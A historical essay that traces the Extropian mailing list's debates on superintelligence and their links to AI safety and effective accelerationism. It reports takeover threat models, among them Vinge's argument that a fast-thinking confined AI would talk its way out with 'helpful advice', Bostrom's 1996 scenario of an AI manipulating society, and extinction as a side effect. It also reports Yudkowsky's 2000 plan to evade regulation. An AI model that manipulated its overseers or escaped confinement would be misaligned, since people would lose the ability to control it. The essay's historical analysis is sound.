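# The Shared Extropian Ancestry of AI Safety and Effective Accelerationism

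## The Extropian movement and the two later camps

Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) recounts an online meeting on 9 January 2026 at which four old members of the Extropians mailing list disagreed about whether artificial intelligence will kill everyone. The list belonged to a small transhumanist movement of the late 1980s and 1990s. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. This view does not include a forecast, so a transhumanist may expect the same technologies to cure old age or to end the human race. Extropianism was a branch of transhumanism that the philosopher Max More set out from 1988. Its name comes from "extropy", a word that More's collaborator Tom Bell coined and that More defined as a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. Extropy is a metaphorical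 opposite of entropy, which in physics measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a system's overall state.

In the dispute of the 2020s, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI as able as a person across most tasks, and superintelligence far exceeds the best people at nearly all of them. The singularity is the point at which someone creates smarter-than-human intelligence, and on this view no one can predict what happens afterward. The inventor Ray Kurzweil instead uses the word for a period of very fast change.

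AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe. Its members disagree about whether development should pause. Some believe that superintelligence built with present methods would probably or certainly kill everyone, and critics call these people "doomers". Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its adherents want AI and other technology developed as fast as possible, with little central control. Both camps include Extropian ideas and some former Extropians, but the evidence of Extropian ancestry is much stronger for AI safety than for e/acc.

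### The magazine, the institute and the mailing list

Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, coined "extropy" in January 1988, before the movement began, while he was studying entropy as a measure of information. In T0Morrow (1997), a message to the mailing list under his screen name, Bell said he had passed over "negentropy" because it already had a narrow technical meaning. Bell and More, an Englishman from Bristol, published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. More once gave the year as 1989 but accepted a reader's correction in More (2000).

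According to Deku-shrub, who pieced together the magazine's early run for the web forum LessWrong, *Extropy* was first subtitled "Vaccine for Future Shock" and later "Journal of Transhumanist Thought". "Future shock" is Alvin Toffler's phrase for the distress caused by too much change. Reboil's *Extropy*, an online index of the magazine, lists 17 issues from 1988 to 1996, with articles by the roboticist Hans Moravec, the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle and the cryptographers Hal Finney and Nick Szabo.

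According to Natasha Vita-More, the Extropy Institute's last president, More and Bell founded the institute in 1990 (*Extropy Institute's Future*, 2006). The mailing list followed in 1991. More confirmed in 2001 that "Perry" had started it, and another message in the thread, *Diminishing degrees of separation*, gives the full name, Perry E. Metzger. Finney (1996) recalled joining the list in August 1991, which supports the 1991 date.

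More's leaflet *Extropy Institute information* (1997) gives a fair idea of what Extropians discussed. It advertises material on anti-aging drugs, encryption, competing currencies, artificial wombs, investment tips and the abolition of income tax. Machine intelligence appears near the end of the list. The Observer (1995) described the members as "a science faction" of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers and libertarians who were tired of gloomy talk about finite resources.

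*A double feature on the extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, names several members who are important to the later history: Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became the best-known advocate of stopping AI development; the philosopher Nick Bostrom; the economist Robin Hanson; and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. It also lists Finney, Szabo and Wei Dai, all candidates for the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. "Member" is used loosely here, since More's leaflet records Minsky as the keynote speaker at the institute's second conference, in Santa Monica in June 1995, which is a much weaker connection than years of daily posting.

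The institute held five conferences. On 3 May 2006 Vita-More announced that the board had voted unanimously to close it, calling its mission "essentially completed". The board wanted instead to promote the Proactionary Principle, More's rule for weighing the harm done by restricting a technology along with the harm done by the technology itself. Discussion continued after the institute closed, and the archive browser described in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* covers 256,000 messages over 20 years.

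### The Extropian Principles

Max More wrote down the principles that members were supposed to share, and revised them repeatedly. As Finney remembered the 1991 version, it included "Cooperative Diversity" but nothing yet on technology. When a member later asked for the originals, Newstrom, another subscriber, could find nothing older than 1992. Version 2.6 circulated from 1995 or early 1996 (surviving copies differ on the date), version 3.0 came out in 1998, and version 3.11 in September 2003. Because the politics changed between versions, anyone who appeals to "the Extropian Principles" has to say which version they mean.

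| Version 2.6 (1995–96) | Version 3.0 (1998) |
|---|---|
| Boundless Expansion | Perpetual Progress |
| Self-Transformation | Self-Transformation |
| Dynamic Optimism | Practical Optimism |
| Intelligent Technology | Intelligent Technology |
| Spontaneous Order | Open Society |
| (mostly under Self-Transformation) | Self-Direction |
| (mostly under Self-Transformation) | Rational Thinking |

**Boundless Expansion**, later **Perpetual Progress**, is the demand for more intelligence, more wisdom and a longer life, without any final limit. A 1992 text that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted also includes "personal power", which later versions changed to "effectiveness". The lifespan that Extropians sought went from "unlimited" to "indefinite" to "open-ended". In both the 1996 and 1998 versions of *The Extropian Principles*, More denied that growth needs to be restrained. In the 1996 version, which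 he posted to the list, he also attacked environmentalists who "hallucinate" catastrophe and issue doomsday predictions. He left that attack out of the 1998 version, where he asked Extropians to steer between complacence and recklessness.

**Self-Transformation** applies the same ambition to the individual, through drugs, computers, training in clear thinking and eventually changes to the brain. Version 2.6 explicitly included "biostasis" (preserving the dead for later revival) and "uploading" (transferring a personality out of its biological body). Version 3.0 dropped both from this principle and added emotional refinement and better relationships.

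**Dynamic Optimism**, renamed **Practical Optimism** in version 3.0, is a resolve to adopt positive expectations because they support action. In version 2.6, its section includes a sentence on the singularity, which More described as a time of change so fast that no one can foresee life beyond it. He attributed this idea only to "some of us." The sentence does not mention machine intelligence, and More left it out in 1998.

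Under **Intelligent Technology**, Extropians use science to overcome "natural" limits and expect people to eventually combine with their machines. Version 3.0 added that technology is a means and never an end in itself. Both versions listed AI among the technologies that would speed up the transformation. The corresponding list in *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003) omits AI but keeps "intelligent agents".

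The largest change was the removal of Spontaneous Order as a principle. The term means order that no one plans, such as the pattern of prices that emerges when many people trade. Version 2.6 described the free market as an embodiment of the principle and listed democracy with tribalism, feudalism and authoritarianism among the systems that people were leaving behind. Members noticed a flaw in the concept. Finney passed on the objection that everything that happens without a miracle is in some sense spontaneous, so a government could count as spontaneous order too.

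The movement's politics also caused friction with other transhumanists. In October 1997 Bostrom wrote that Extropianism differs from transhumanism in general by favouring something like anarcho-capitalism, a society in which private firms and contracts replace the state. After More objected, Bostrom (1997) withdrew the claim and apologised, but still wondered whether Extropians at least favoured something broadly libertarian. More (1997) maintained that the Principles had never included libertarianism as a defining idea, which is hard to reconcile with version 2.6, the current text at the time.

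**Open Society**, the 1998 replacement, takes its name from the philosopher Karl Popper, who valued institutions that people can criticise and correct. It calls for free speech, the rule of law and decentralised power, and it renounces attachment to any particular economic structure. It allows hierarchies so long as people may leave them. The people More thanked for commenting on the drafts include Peter Voss, who introduced the 2026 debate, and Bostrom. The new text was milder but still recognisably libertarian in its sympathies, and the reading list changed in the same way. More added Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* and dropped Jan Narveson's *The Libertarian Idea*, but he kept Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, a case for anarcho-capitalism, among the ten books he recommended first.

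Walker (2000), a member who had been chanting the old principles to herself for years, found the new ones "politically correct" and complained that Spontaneous Order had been expanded into three dull principles. She was only partly right about where the three came from. Much of Self-Direction, which rejects coercion and holds people responsible for their own choices, comes from the old section on Self-Transformation. So does the core of Rational Thinking, which calls for rejecting dogma and admitting error readily.

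### Passages for speed and passages for caution

Someone who wants to speed up AI can quote the Principles at length. Perpetual Progress aims to "sustain and quicken" the evolution of intelligence. Practical Optimism tells Extropians to keep up the pace of progress by supporting research, and Intelligent Technology favours "surging ahead". Open Society may be the most useful to an opponent of regulation, since it denies that any group of experts can understand and control an economy, and rejects experts who try to do so by force. Under that principle, it would be hard to justify a government board with the power to decide who may train a large AI model.

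The cautious passages are fewer, but one appears as early as version 2.6, which favoured the "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" in the same sentence that rejected stifling evolutionary advance. Version 3.0 added, under Open Society, that Extropians are radical in intent but cautious in approach, because changes to complex systems have unintended consequences. Although More aimed that remark at social engineering, it applies at least as well to the release of a new kind of mind. Rational Thinking also supports caution, because a person who concludes that a favourite technology is dangerous, and says so, is following that principle.

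The Principles mostly lack an account of risks that one person imposes on everyone else. Their model case is an adult who chooses to take an untested drug, bears the result and resents official interference. A machine that might kill everyone is different because the people at risk never volunteered. An advocate of a pause could still build on two phrases. The Open Society principle allows all ideas to be tried "with the consent of those involved", and the 2003 version, which otherwise rejects coercing adults of sound mind, makes an exception for self-protection. The advocate would then have to explain how a state strong enough to enforce the pause fits with a principle that opposes dangerous concentrations of coercive power.

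### How to test a claim of descent

One short Extropian document contains passages that fit both camps, so finding a sentence that sounds like a later movement is not enough to show that the movement descends from the Extropians. Better support can come from shared people and institutions, the texts that the later movement cites, and shared doctrines.

Links through people and institutions are the easiest to check. If a member of the list founded a later organisation, or an Extropian funded one, there are messages and dates to show it. These links prove that people were in contact, but they prove much less about what those people believed. The four participants in the 2026 debate, for example, shared a mailing list for years and came to disagree about the survival of humanity.

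A movement's citations show what its founders thought they were building on, if they cited those texts to use them rather than reject them. By this measure, e/acc seems at most distantly related to Extropianism. Its founding text cites a physicist's theory of life and Nick Land, a British philosopher who treats capitalism and technology as a single process that drives itself and should be intensified. The text also distinguishes e/acc from transhumanism.

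A shared belief is weakest as evidence of a historical link between two groups when the belief is common. Many people who have never heard of Max More believe that technology improves life. An unusual belief, or an unusual combination of beliefs, is stronger evidence, and it is strongest when a person or a citation also connects the groups.

Resemblance alone does not establish descent, because it has other explanations. Two movements may have read the same books. More's reading list included Hayek on liberty, Rand, and *Order Out of Chaos* by Ilya Prigogine and Isabelle Stengers, on how order arises in physical systems. Someone who read those books in 2022 could arrive at something close to Extropianism without reading *Extropy*. People also invent the same thing independently, as happened with the movement's name. The novelist Diane Duane used "extropy" for a possible transhuman destiny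 in a 1983 *Star Trek* novel, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Special Report*. J. Neil Schulman used "extropic" in another novel that year. T0Morrow (1996) reported that he had not known Schulman's word when he coined his own, which he thought a fairly obvious derivation from "entropy".

The same doubt applies to larger claims. The essay *The Future Is Extropian* describes Bitcoin, AGI research, the rationalist movement and the study of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential) as descended from the list. A summary of the essay leaves open whether similar ideas arose separately under the same technological pressures. The essay's author administered the list in 1996 and was a director of the institute from 2001 to 2004, and so has both first-hand knowledge of the history and a stake in how it is told.

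## What Extropians expected of superintelligent machines, 1988 to 1999

The mailing list archive lets us check the part of that essay's claim that concerns existential risk. Maxwell Tabarrok read the archive for *A double feature on the extropians* in 2023 and repeatedly found that members had covered much of today's argument about AI and existential risk in 1996. The messages support him. Over six days around the start of September 1996, members argued about whether a single malicious AI could wipe out humanity, how long it would take, and what might stop it. By then Hans Moravec and Vernor Vinge had published the two best-known accounts of what superintelligent machines would do to people.

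### Moravec's heirs and Vinge's prisoner

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which would inherit human culture but not human genes. He expected them to displace biological people. He did not consider this a catastrophe, partly because people who wanted to keep up would be able to transfer their own minds into machines.

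*The Extropian Creed*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, gives a harsher account of Moravec's views. In Goertzel's paraphrase, Moravec holds that humans will come to look like a failed experiment, and that some people and cultures are already worse failures than others. The critic Mark Dery objected that he would not compare people at the bottom of the economic ladder to failed strains of reptile. Moravec replied, "But I would." Goertzel remarked that, put this way, Extropianism starts to look like a dangerous fringe philosophy. Moravec also had a milder scenario, in which old-style humans keep the Earth and ruthless competition prevails everywhere else.

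Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was much less comfortable with the prospect. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from a computer, from a large network that "wakes up" along with its users, from close links between people and machines, or from biology. He argued that the change would be sudden. Humans solve problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can try things out in their heads. A mind that ran such trials much faster still would speed up progress again, including progress in designing even better minds.

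The statistician I. J. Good had described this runaway process in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Vinge thought this condition hopeless because such a machine would no more be humanity's tool, in his view, than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Eric Drexler had proposed that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them physically or building rules into them, and examining whatever they produced. Vinge rejected both methods. He argued against physical confinement by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have a year to think for every 32 seconds of the masters' time, and within a few years of his own time he could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set him free. Vinge expected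 that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous model.

Vinge used competition again to argue that no one could prevent the singularity. Even if every government understood and feared the danger, each advance in automation would bring such large economic and military advantages that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. He believed both that superhuman machines might exterminate humanity and that laws could not stop people from building them. People in the later dispute usually hold only one of these beliefs.

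People could still influence how it happened. Vinge recommended more work on "intelligence amplification", or using computers to make people smarter. He suggested chess tournaments for teams of humans and machines, better software for group work, and direct connections to the nervous system. He thought this was an easier route to superintelligence than pure AI, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He had also hoped to show that it was safer, but admitted that he could not. He worried that amplifying individuals might create "a rather sinister elite", and that a mind built from nothing might turn out kinder than humans, who were shaped by millions of years of deadly competition. He said only that amplification might give people more options, and he did not want it to take funding from AI research.

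### Six days on the list in 1996

The September argument took place in a thread called *Thinking about the future*. Robin Hanson had objected that Max More relied too much on an AI's values to keep people safe and too little on social institutions. Hanson thought law and the threat of force were robust ways to prevent violence. On 30 August 1996 Nick Bostrom, writing from a London School of Economics address, asked whether Hanson really meant that a somewhat malicious AI would leave people alone because hurting them was illegal and the police would come. Hanson answered that he did. In the worst case, he wrote, "we would hunt it down and kill it", and if that did not deter it enough, people might kill all its kin as well.

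Bostrom replied on 3 September by describing a machine that thinks a million times faster than a human brain. It could steer a whole society without fighting the police, by making suggestions that each seemed reasonable while appearing to care about everyone's welfare. How much manipulation this required would depend on how close humanity already was to a disaster, such as a deadly virus produced by accident in medical research, or an incident that increased hatred between China and the United States. Bostrom concluded that if there were only one full-blown AI and it was malicious, it could probably annihilate humanity within decades.

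Hanson granted the case of a single hostile machine, but objected that in practice no AI would be very far ahead of the others, so they could police each other. A reply on 4 September, apparently Bostrom's, argued that once an AI was intelligent enough to think of a radical improvement to its own design, the improvement would make it better at finding the next one, and it could leave its rivals behind. The two men disagreed mostly about whether one AI could get too far ahead for the others to police.

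Dan Clemmensen, whom the reply credited with the idea of self-accelerating improvement, thought Bostrom's estimate of decades was far too long. He thought a machine that wanted to destroy humanity could do it within weeks. Even without malice, he wrote, an AI would probably destroy humanity "as a side effect" unless it actively aimed to preserve humanity. He applied this to any superintelligence that could rapidly enlarge itself, whether or not it was purely a machine.

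The most hopeful answer came the same evening from Eric Watt Forste (1996), in *Thinking about the future*. He accepted that a superintelligence could manipulate or destroy a civilisation but doubted that it would keep wanting to. He argued that a mind with many projects would find human cooperation useful for most of them, so its other aims would override a basic urge to destroy, much as the desire for sex, money and influence overrides bloodlust in most people. Forste admitted that he might be "an ostrich about this" and asked for counterarguments. Clemmensen's message already contained one. Forste was arguing against a machine that hates people, and his argument holds only while keeping them alive is more useful to the machine than what it could do without them. A machine that is indifferent to people, and can soon do everything for itself, has no such reason to spare them.

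Merging with machines also raised worries about who would get to do it. Vinge had mentioned the danger of an elite in 1993, and it came up again in a thread of February 1998 called *Singularity or Holocaust?*. One message described a person who uses amplified intelligence to earn money, buys better equipment with it, and moves further and further ahead of a slightly less bright neighbour. The writer doubted that equalising forces could keep the gap finite. Philip Witham gave a characteristically Extropian reply on 26 February, arguing that the market was a very powerful equalising force and pointing to the spread of personal computers.

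### The 1998 exchange on Vinge's singularity

By 1998 Hanson had lost patience with discussions of the singularity that kept changing topic. As he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Moravec and Drexler were invited but sent nothing. Vinge replied to the comments, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians list.

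In his own comment, Hanson argued that smarter minds will make still smarter minds ever faster only if each improvement is as easy as the last. In practice, people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and later years of study add less. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating. Computers had made engineers far more capable, but Moore's law, the regular doubling of the power of chips, had not sped up because the design problems had become harder as well. Hanson also argued that a faster or smarter mind makes some kinds of production cheaper, which raises world output once but does not make it grow faster from then on.

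That June, Hanson set out a fuller model in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), which described two modes of economic growth. In the slow, familiar mode, impatience limits investment, because people want to consume some of their wealth now and demand a return for waiting. In the fast mode, returns are so high that only the world's total wealth limits investment. Historical trends suggested a switch to the fast mode in about 150 years. A new technology would have to raise returns enormously to make the switch happen sooner.

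On the list, Hanson picked out a calculation by Eliezer Yudkowsky as the nearest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for an explosion. In the calculation, computers as able as people take over the work of improving computers and need two years to double their speed. At double speed, the next two years of work take one calendar year, the next take six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, at which point computing power becomes infinite. Hanson replied that far more people were working on computer hardware than half a century before, yet the doubling time had not shrunk in proportion. He added that nobody would expect it to halve if the number of researchers doubled the next year. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the calculation to illustrate positive feedback, and that it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and, above all, better thinking as opposed to faster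 thinking.

The argument about whether the world after the singularity would be "unknowable" ended more quickly. Hanson said in *Clarifying Timing Claims*, a message of 7 September, that Vinge had mostly convinced him the word was not meant literally, and that the central issue was now the speed of the change. Hal Finney suggested that problem-solving ability might rise a million times or more once most of the world's thinking took place in computers. Hanson answered that even then the economy might double about every two years, and he was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge. The world economy normally takes around two decades to double, so even a prediction of the greatest boom in history could fail Hanson's test for a singularity.

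Yudkowsky said that Moravec and Drexler agreed with him. Hanson asked whether they all meant the same thing, and why, if so many experts agreed, he could find no coherent published analysis. He had already given up on working out exactly what Vinge meant. As far as he could tell, Vinge's "singularity" meant only that big changes would come with superhuman minds.

Bostrom's contribution matters more to the later history of AI safety. He objected to making unpredictability part of the definition, because if nothing could be known about the world after the singularity, no one would have a reason to try to make it go well. He thought a great deal could be known, because a superintelligence would have the power to make the world fit its values, and the people who built it could influence those values. He thought it would not outgrow them and adopt a nobler purpose. He saw nothing implausible in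 a superintelligence whose only aim was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, although he could not imagine why anyone would build one. The danger he now described was a serious mistake by the builders, rather than the malice he had described two years earlier.

Anders Sandberg doubted that any single group could get far enough ahead for its values to decide everything. The United States built nuclear weapons first but could not stop others from building them. Sandberg expected a superintelligence to emerge likewise among competing groups and early prototypes, and its owner would have to detect and prevent every rival project. Hanson had made the same point in 1996 about AIs keeping each other in check, and Sandberg's argument applied it to the people who build them.

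### More on the pace of change, in 1998 and 2025

In his comment "Singularity Meets Economy", Max More had no doubt that people would eventually build AI as able as a human, but he questioned whether superintelligence would follow almost automatically. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not yet made anyone much smarter. An AI that thought faster would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. He thought large improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

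He was even more sceptical that everything would change within weeks of the first superintelligence. To alter the world, it would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of them slow. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity gains began to show, because they first had to reorganise their work. More therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He allowed that millions of fast minds working together would bring impressively swift improvements, and that physical change could come quickly if advanced robotics and nanotechnology arrived before the superintelligence.

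Vinge replied that a slow transition, or "soft takeoff", would be "ever so much safer". He hoped for one but expected the change to be extremely fast. He feared a sudden leap during an arms race, in which two states, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win for good, would spy on each other with better and better technology and take very large risks in the final hours. He wrote that this "might be a real extinction event".

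Vinge's reply shows how much More's forecast matters. If change has to wait for institutions and markets, people have time to notice and correct mistakes. But More's argument is about speed, and a slow transition could still end badly if machines gradually acquired most of the money and decision-making power. His argument is also weaker wherever machines don't need slow human partners, which is why his exception for robotics is important.

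More returned to the subject in 2025 with a series of essays. The first, "Putting Brakes on the Singularity", appeared on 22 June, and "The Non-Singular Singularity" followed on 24 August. Like the second essay, his 1998 comment accepted that an enormous change would come but denied that it would come at a single point. In 1998 he expected the ordinary friction of experiments, organisations and trade to slow the change without governments or anyone else having to intervene.

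### Successors, mergers and a gradual change

By 1999, Extropians could choose among three attitudes to superintelligent machines. The boldest was to welcome them as successors, as Moravec did. Yudkowsky, who was then trying to bring about the singularity as soon as possible, went further. In his comment for Hanson, he declared that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not humanity. Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with this but distrusted the feeling. He noted that many of the most successful ideologies had told people that something was both good and inevitable, whether or not it was true.

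Others hoped to merge with the machines, so that there would be no separate successors to fear. Alexander Chislenko argued that the singularity seems like death only to people who think of themselves as fixed objects, and advised them to think of themselves as processes. Vinge's best case was that humans would become their own successors. But he thought a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would start to repeat itself like a tape loop, and one that grew enough to avoid this might have little fellow feeling left for the person it had once been. In a summary on his page *The Economics of Science Fiction*, Hanson predicted that cheap copying of uploaded minds would lower wages and raise total wealth. He concluded that people would do better to accept uploads, or at worst tax them, than to delay or segregate them.

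The third attitude was to doubt that there would be a sudden break. More held both this attitude and the second, since he thought superintelligence would most likely come from a closer integration of people and machines. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who wrote for the exchange, added that a superintelligence might not compete with people, just as humans and bacteria can both be called the dominant form of life on Earth because they occupy different niches.

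Even the people most afraid of the machines did not call for a halt to their development. Vinge thought a ban would fail. Clemmensen thought humanity would last only weeks against a hostile AI, but he hoped the machine would develop a morality that included preserving humanity or, better, "the uplifting of all humans". In September 1996 he was still trying to work out how transhumanists could help bring that about.

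## From hastening the singularity to Friendly AI, 1996 to 2004

Soon after joining the list, Eliezer Yudkowsky decided that its members talked too much. In November 1996, when he was 17, they were discussing someone who had praised nanotechnology, the proposed building of things atom by atom, in *Fortune* magazine. Several members suggested contacting this person, but nobody did, so Yudkowsky wrote the letter himself. He explained in *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky, 1996) that "the concept of actually DOING something is apparently foreign to these people." In 2004 he still wanted to build a superintelligence, but he no longer trusted it to work out what was right on its own.

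### A mind that would discover morality

Because of that trust, moving fast had seemed safe. Yudkowsky reconstructed his early reasoning in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of twelve autobiographical posts in the series *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*. He warned readers not to rely on his memory and said that rereading his old writing was too painful. But the mailing list archive preserves much of what he wrote at the time.

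As Yudkowsky remembered it, his argument in 1997 was that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth the same, so it makes no difference whether anyone builds a superintelligence. But life might have a meaning. Philosophers had failed to find it in 2,500 years, so the problem was probably too hard for human minds, and people should build a better mind to solve it. His answer to the objection that the machine might exterminate humanity was that either extermination would be the right thing to do, or nothing was right or wrong and the objection had no force.

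The arithmetic in this argument is sound. If *p* is the probability that life has a meaning, the expected advantage of building the machine is *p* times its advantage in that case, plus (1 − *p*) times zero. A small *p* shrinks the advantage but cannot reverse it. The mistake is that the argument omits a case. Yudkowsky later noticed that he had taken "right" to mean whatever reasoning would compel any mind at all to do. He had left out the possibility that human survival matters to humans even though no logic would make a machine care about it. A brilliant machine could then kill everyone without making any error of reasoning.

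Nick Bostrom pointed to this gap at the time. In a message that Yudkowsky (1998) answered on 6 December, Bostrom accepted that a sufficiently intelligent mind might recognise good and bad, but doubted that it would necessarily be motivated to act accordingly. He wanted builders to give superintelligences strong moral drives and to attach great value to human survival. Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer." He thought that the machine should look for correct answers, whatever they turned out to be, and that it would be immoral to make sure it was kind to people.

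One of Yudkowsky's reasons would fit easily into a later argument for caution. He asked Bostrom to define "human" and imagined a machine that protected humans under too rigid a definition. It would keep people alive forever and forbid them to upload themselves or even relieve their boredom. Any mistake in the original values might grow as the machine improved itself. Bostrom concluded that people should take as many precautions as they had time for, but Yudkowsky concluded that they should not try to choose the values at all. He also thought that delay always made things worse, though how much worse would depend on circumstances.

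### Nanotechnology as the deadline

Yudkowsky had grown up on books that defended technology against predictions of famine and resource shortages. In Yudkowsky (2008), *Raised in Technophilia*, he dated his first doubts to 1997 or 1998, during an argument about whether people could defend themselves against nanotechnological weapons. Some of his fellow enthusiasts thought walls of diamond-like material would protect them. He replied that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon, and that attack had been easier than defence since 1945. By the end of the argument he had realised that humanity could become extinct. He kept his plan to develop AI at full speed, "but now, with a different reason," which was that AI should arrive before nanotechnology.

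Yudkowsky's best-known estimate of the danger, from March 1999, survives in a reply by den Otter, another list member. He gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival, and probably less. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, and thought it could start as early as 2003. His realistic date for an AI that improved itself past human intelligence was 2020, after the expected war, and his most optimistic was 2006. His writing from this period also gives 30% as a made-up probability of war in a worked example, and as the chance that his AI strategy would succeed, a figure he admitted he had "pulled out of thin air".

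Den Otter thought Yudkowsky feared the wrong technology. He considered nanotechnological weapons fairly stupid tools in the hands of fairly stupid people, while a superintelligence would be like a god among monkeys. He proposed moving to Mars and working on uploading there, and argued that a rational person would delay the singularity at almost any cost until he could become superintelligent himself. This went further than anything in the 1996 thread, though den Otter's argument for delay rested on the interests of the person causing it and hardly considered humanity as a whole. That July he called the plan to build a superintelligence and hope for its goodwill "reckless to the point of being suicidal." Yudkowsky replied that he had used almost the same words about trying to slow the singularity.

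### The Plan to Singularity

By then Yudkowsky had started a separate mailing list, the Singularitarians, which he announced to the Extropians as a list for people who wanted to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible". He published their programme on 1 January 2000 and announced it on the Extropians list in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, giving 2010 as the target date. The surviving version, Yudkowsky (2000), *The Plan to Singularity*, includes revisions up to April 2001.

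The argument starts from the rule that making sure there is a future comes before choosing between futures. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world if nobody intervened. He thought the built-in limitations of nuclear weapons had helped keep the Cold War from becoming a nuclear war, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack them. Organisations would race to develop them, use them for blackmail or attack, and try to keep others from getting them, while individuals tried to seize control from within. He cited a discussion on the Extropians list among the arguments that had convinced him. He admitted he could not picture the stages of this collapse.

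A mind much more intelligent than people could prevent the catastrophe if it had enough power. To find out which kind of mind could arrive in time, Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would appear if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first.

| Technology | Expected date at the current rate |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier |
| Adults re-engineered to be more rational | 2015 |
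| AI | 2020 |
| Devices that link a mind to a computer | 2020 |
| People altered in childhood to think better | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |

Yudkowsky chose AI because he thought it the easiest technology to speed up, although it was not the next one expected after nanotechnology. On the list he had argued that human enhancement took too long, since he expected that any major improvement would have to start in infancy. Accelerating AI, he wrote in September 1999, required little more than a desktop computer, a compiler and a good programmer. He therefore wanted a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and redesign itself repeatedly, using each gain in intelligence to make the next redesign, until it passed human ability. It had to be ready by 2010, and preferably by 2005, to arrive before nanotechnology.

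Whether haste follows from this depends on how the danger from AI changes with time. Let *n* be the chance that nanotechnology destroys humanity before anyone builds a superintelligence, and *a* the chance that the superintelligence then does so. Humanity survives with probability (1 − *n*)(1 − *a*). Suppose that *a* is 50% no matter when the superintelligence arrives, and that hurrying cuts *n* from 50% to 20%. Then hurrying raises the chance of survival from 25% to 40%. But if the slower course left time for research that cut *a* to 10%, it would give a 45% chance of survival and be the better choice. These figures are invented, but they show that a person can accept everything Yudkowsky believed about nanotechnology and still reject his conclusion.

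Yudkowsky treated the danger from AI as fixed. On 13 March 2000 he called an AI's motives "a coinflip", and said that nobody could coerce a sufficiently advanced mind even by writing its source code. He argued that if an objective morality existed, the machine would find it, and "neither of us has any influence whatsoever on how it turns out." Two days later he told den Otter that people would have to face the risk from AI sooner or later, and that facing it sooner left less time for something else to kill them. His case for speed therefore depended on his belief about morality, which implied that extra years of preparation would do almost nothing to make the machine safer.

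### Open source, a new industry and no regulators

Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any single team to program. The *Plan* called for a nonprofit institute to write a basic AI architecture and release it as open-source software for anyone to use and improve. His model was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had produced new results in fields from game-playing to chip design. Yudkowsky wanted to begin with tools that found bugs and made software cheaper to write, rather than by replacing human experts, which he considered the classic trap for investors in AI. Companies would have a reason to buy and improve the tools, and because the tools worked on program code, each improvement would also bring AI closer to rewriting itself.

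In the last stage, the institute would run the finished seed AI, which Yudkowsky called the "Last Program", on rented supercomputers. He had earlier wanted to spread the program across the Internet, but dropped the idea mainly because it would attract public protest and regulation. In August 1999 he wrote that, with a worldwide computing network, some open-source seed AI and a poorly secured nanotechnology laboratory connected to the Internet, this stage would be over "before anyone has time to panic." He estimated that it would take about $100,000 to start the project and $300,000 to be sure of keeping it going for three years.

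Yudkowsky adopted a political rule from Dan Clemmensen, who had taken part in the 1996 argument. Clemmensen held that the existing system was good enough to produce a singularity, and that radical reform would only cause upheaval and delay. Yudkowsky shortened this to "Don't meddle." He wanted supporters to resist any attempt to regulate AI and to evade any regulation that passed. He said they should keep copies of their work in several countries, be ready to move to Australia or even China, and if necessary develop the program anonymously, using encryption. He thought a complete ban was unlikely in the United States, and hoped legislators would see that it would only drive the project abroad.

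He also planned for failure. If nanotechnology came before AI, he thought people should build self-sustaining stations in space and have a seed AI design ready that could make up for limited intelligence with raw computing power. If the prospect of nanotechnology set off a nuclear war, an archive in Australia might preserve what people had learned about AI for the next attempt.

Twenty-two years before e/acc began, Yudkowsky wanted to build AI as fast as possible, in the open, and out of reach of regulators, because he was afraid of what would happen if AI came late. The resemblance to e/acc shows that Extropian assumptions could support such a programme, but it is not evidence that the founders of e/acc got theirs from him.

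### The institute the list made possible

In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky was reluctant to found the institute himself and asked readers to suggest someone with the right personality. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to 27 July 2000 and lists Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins as its founders.

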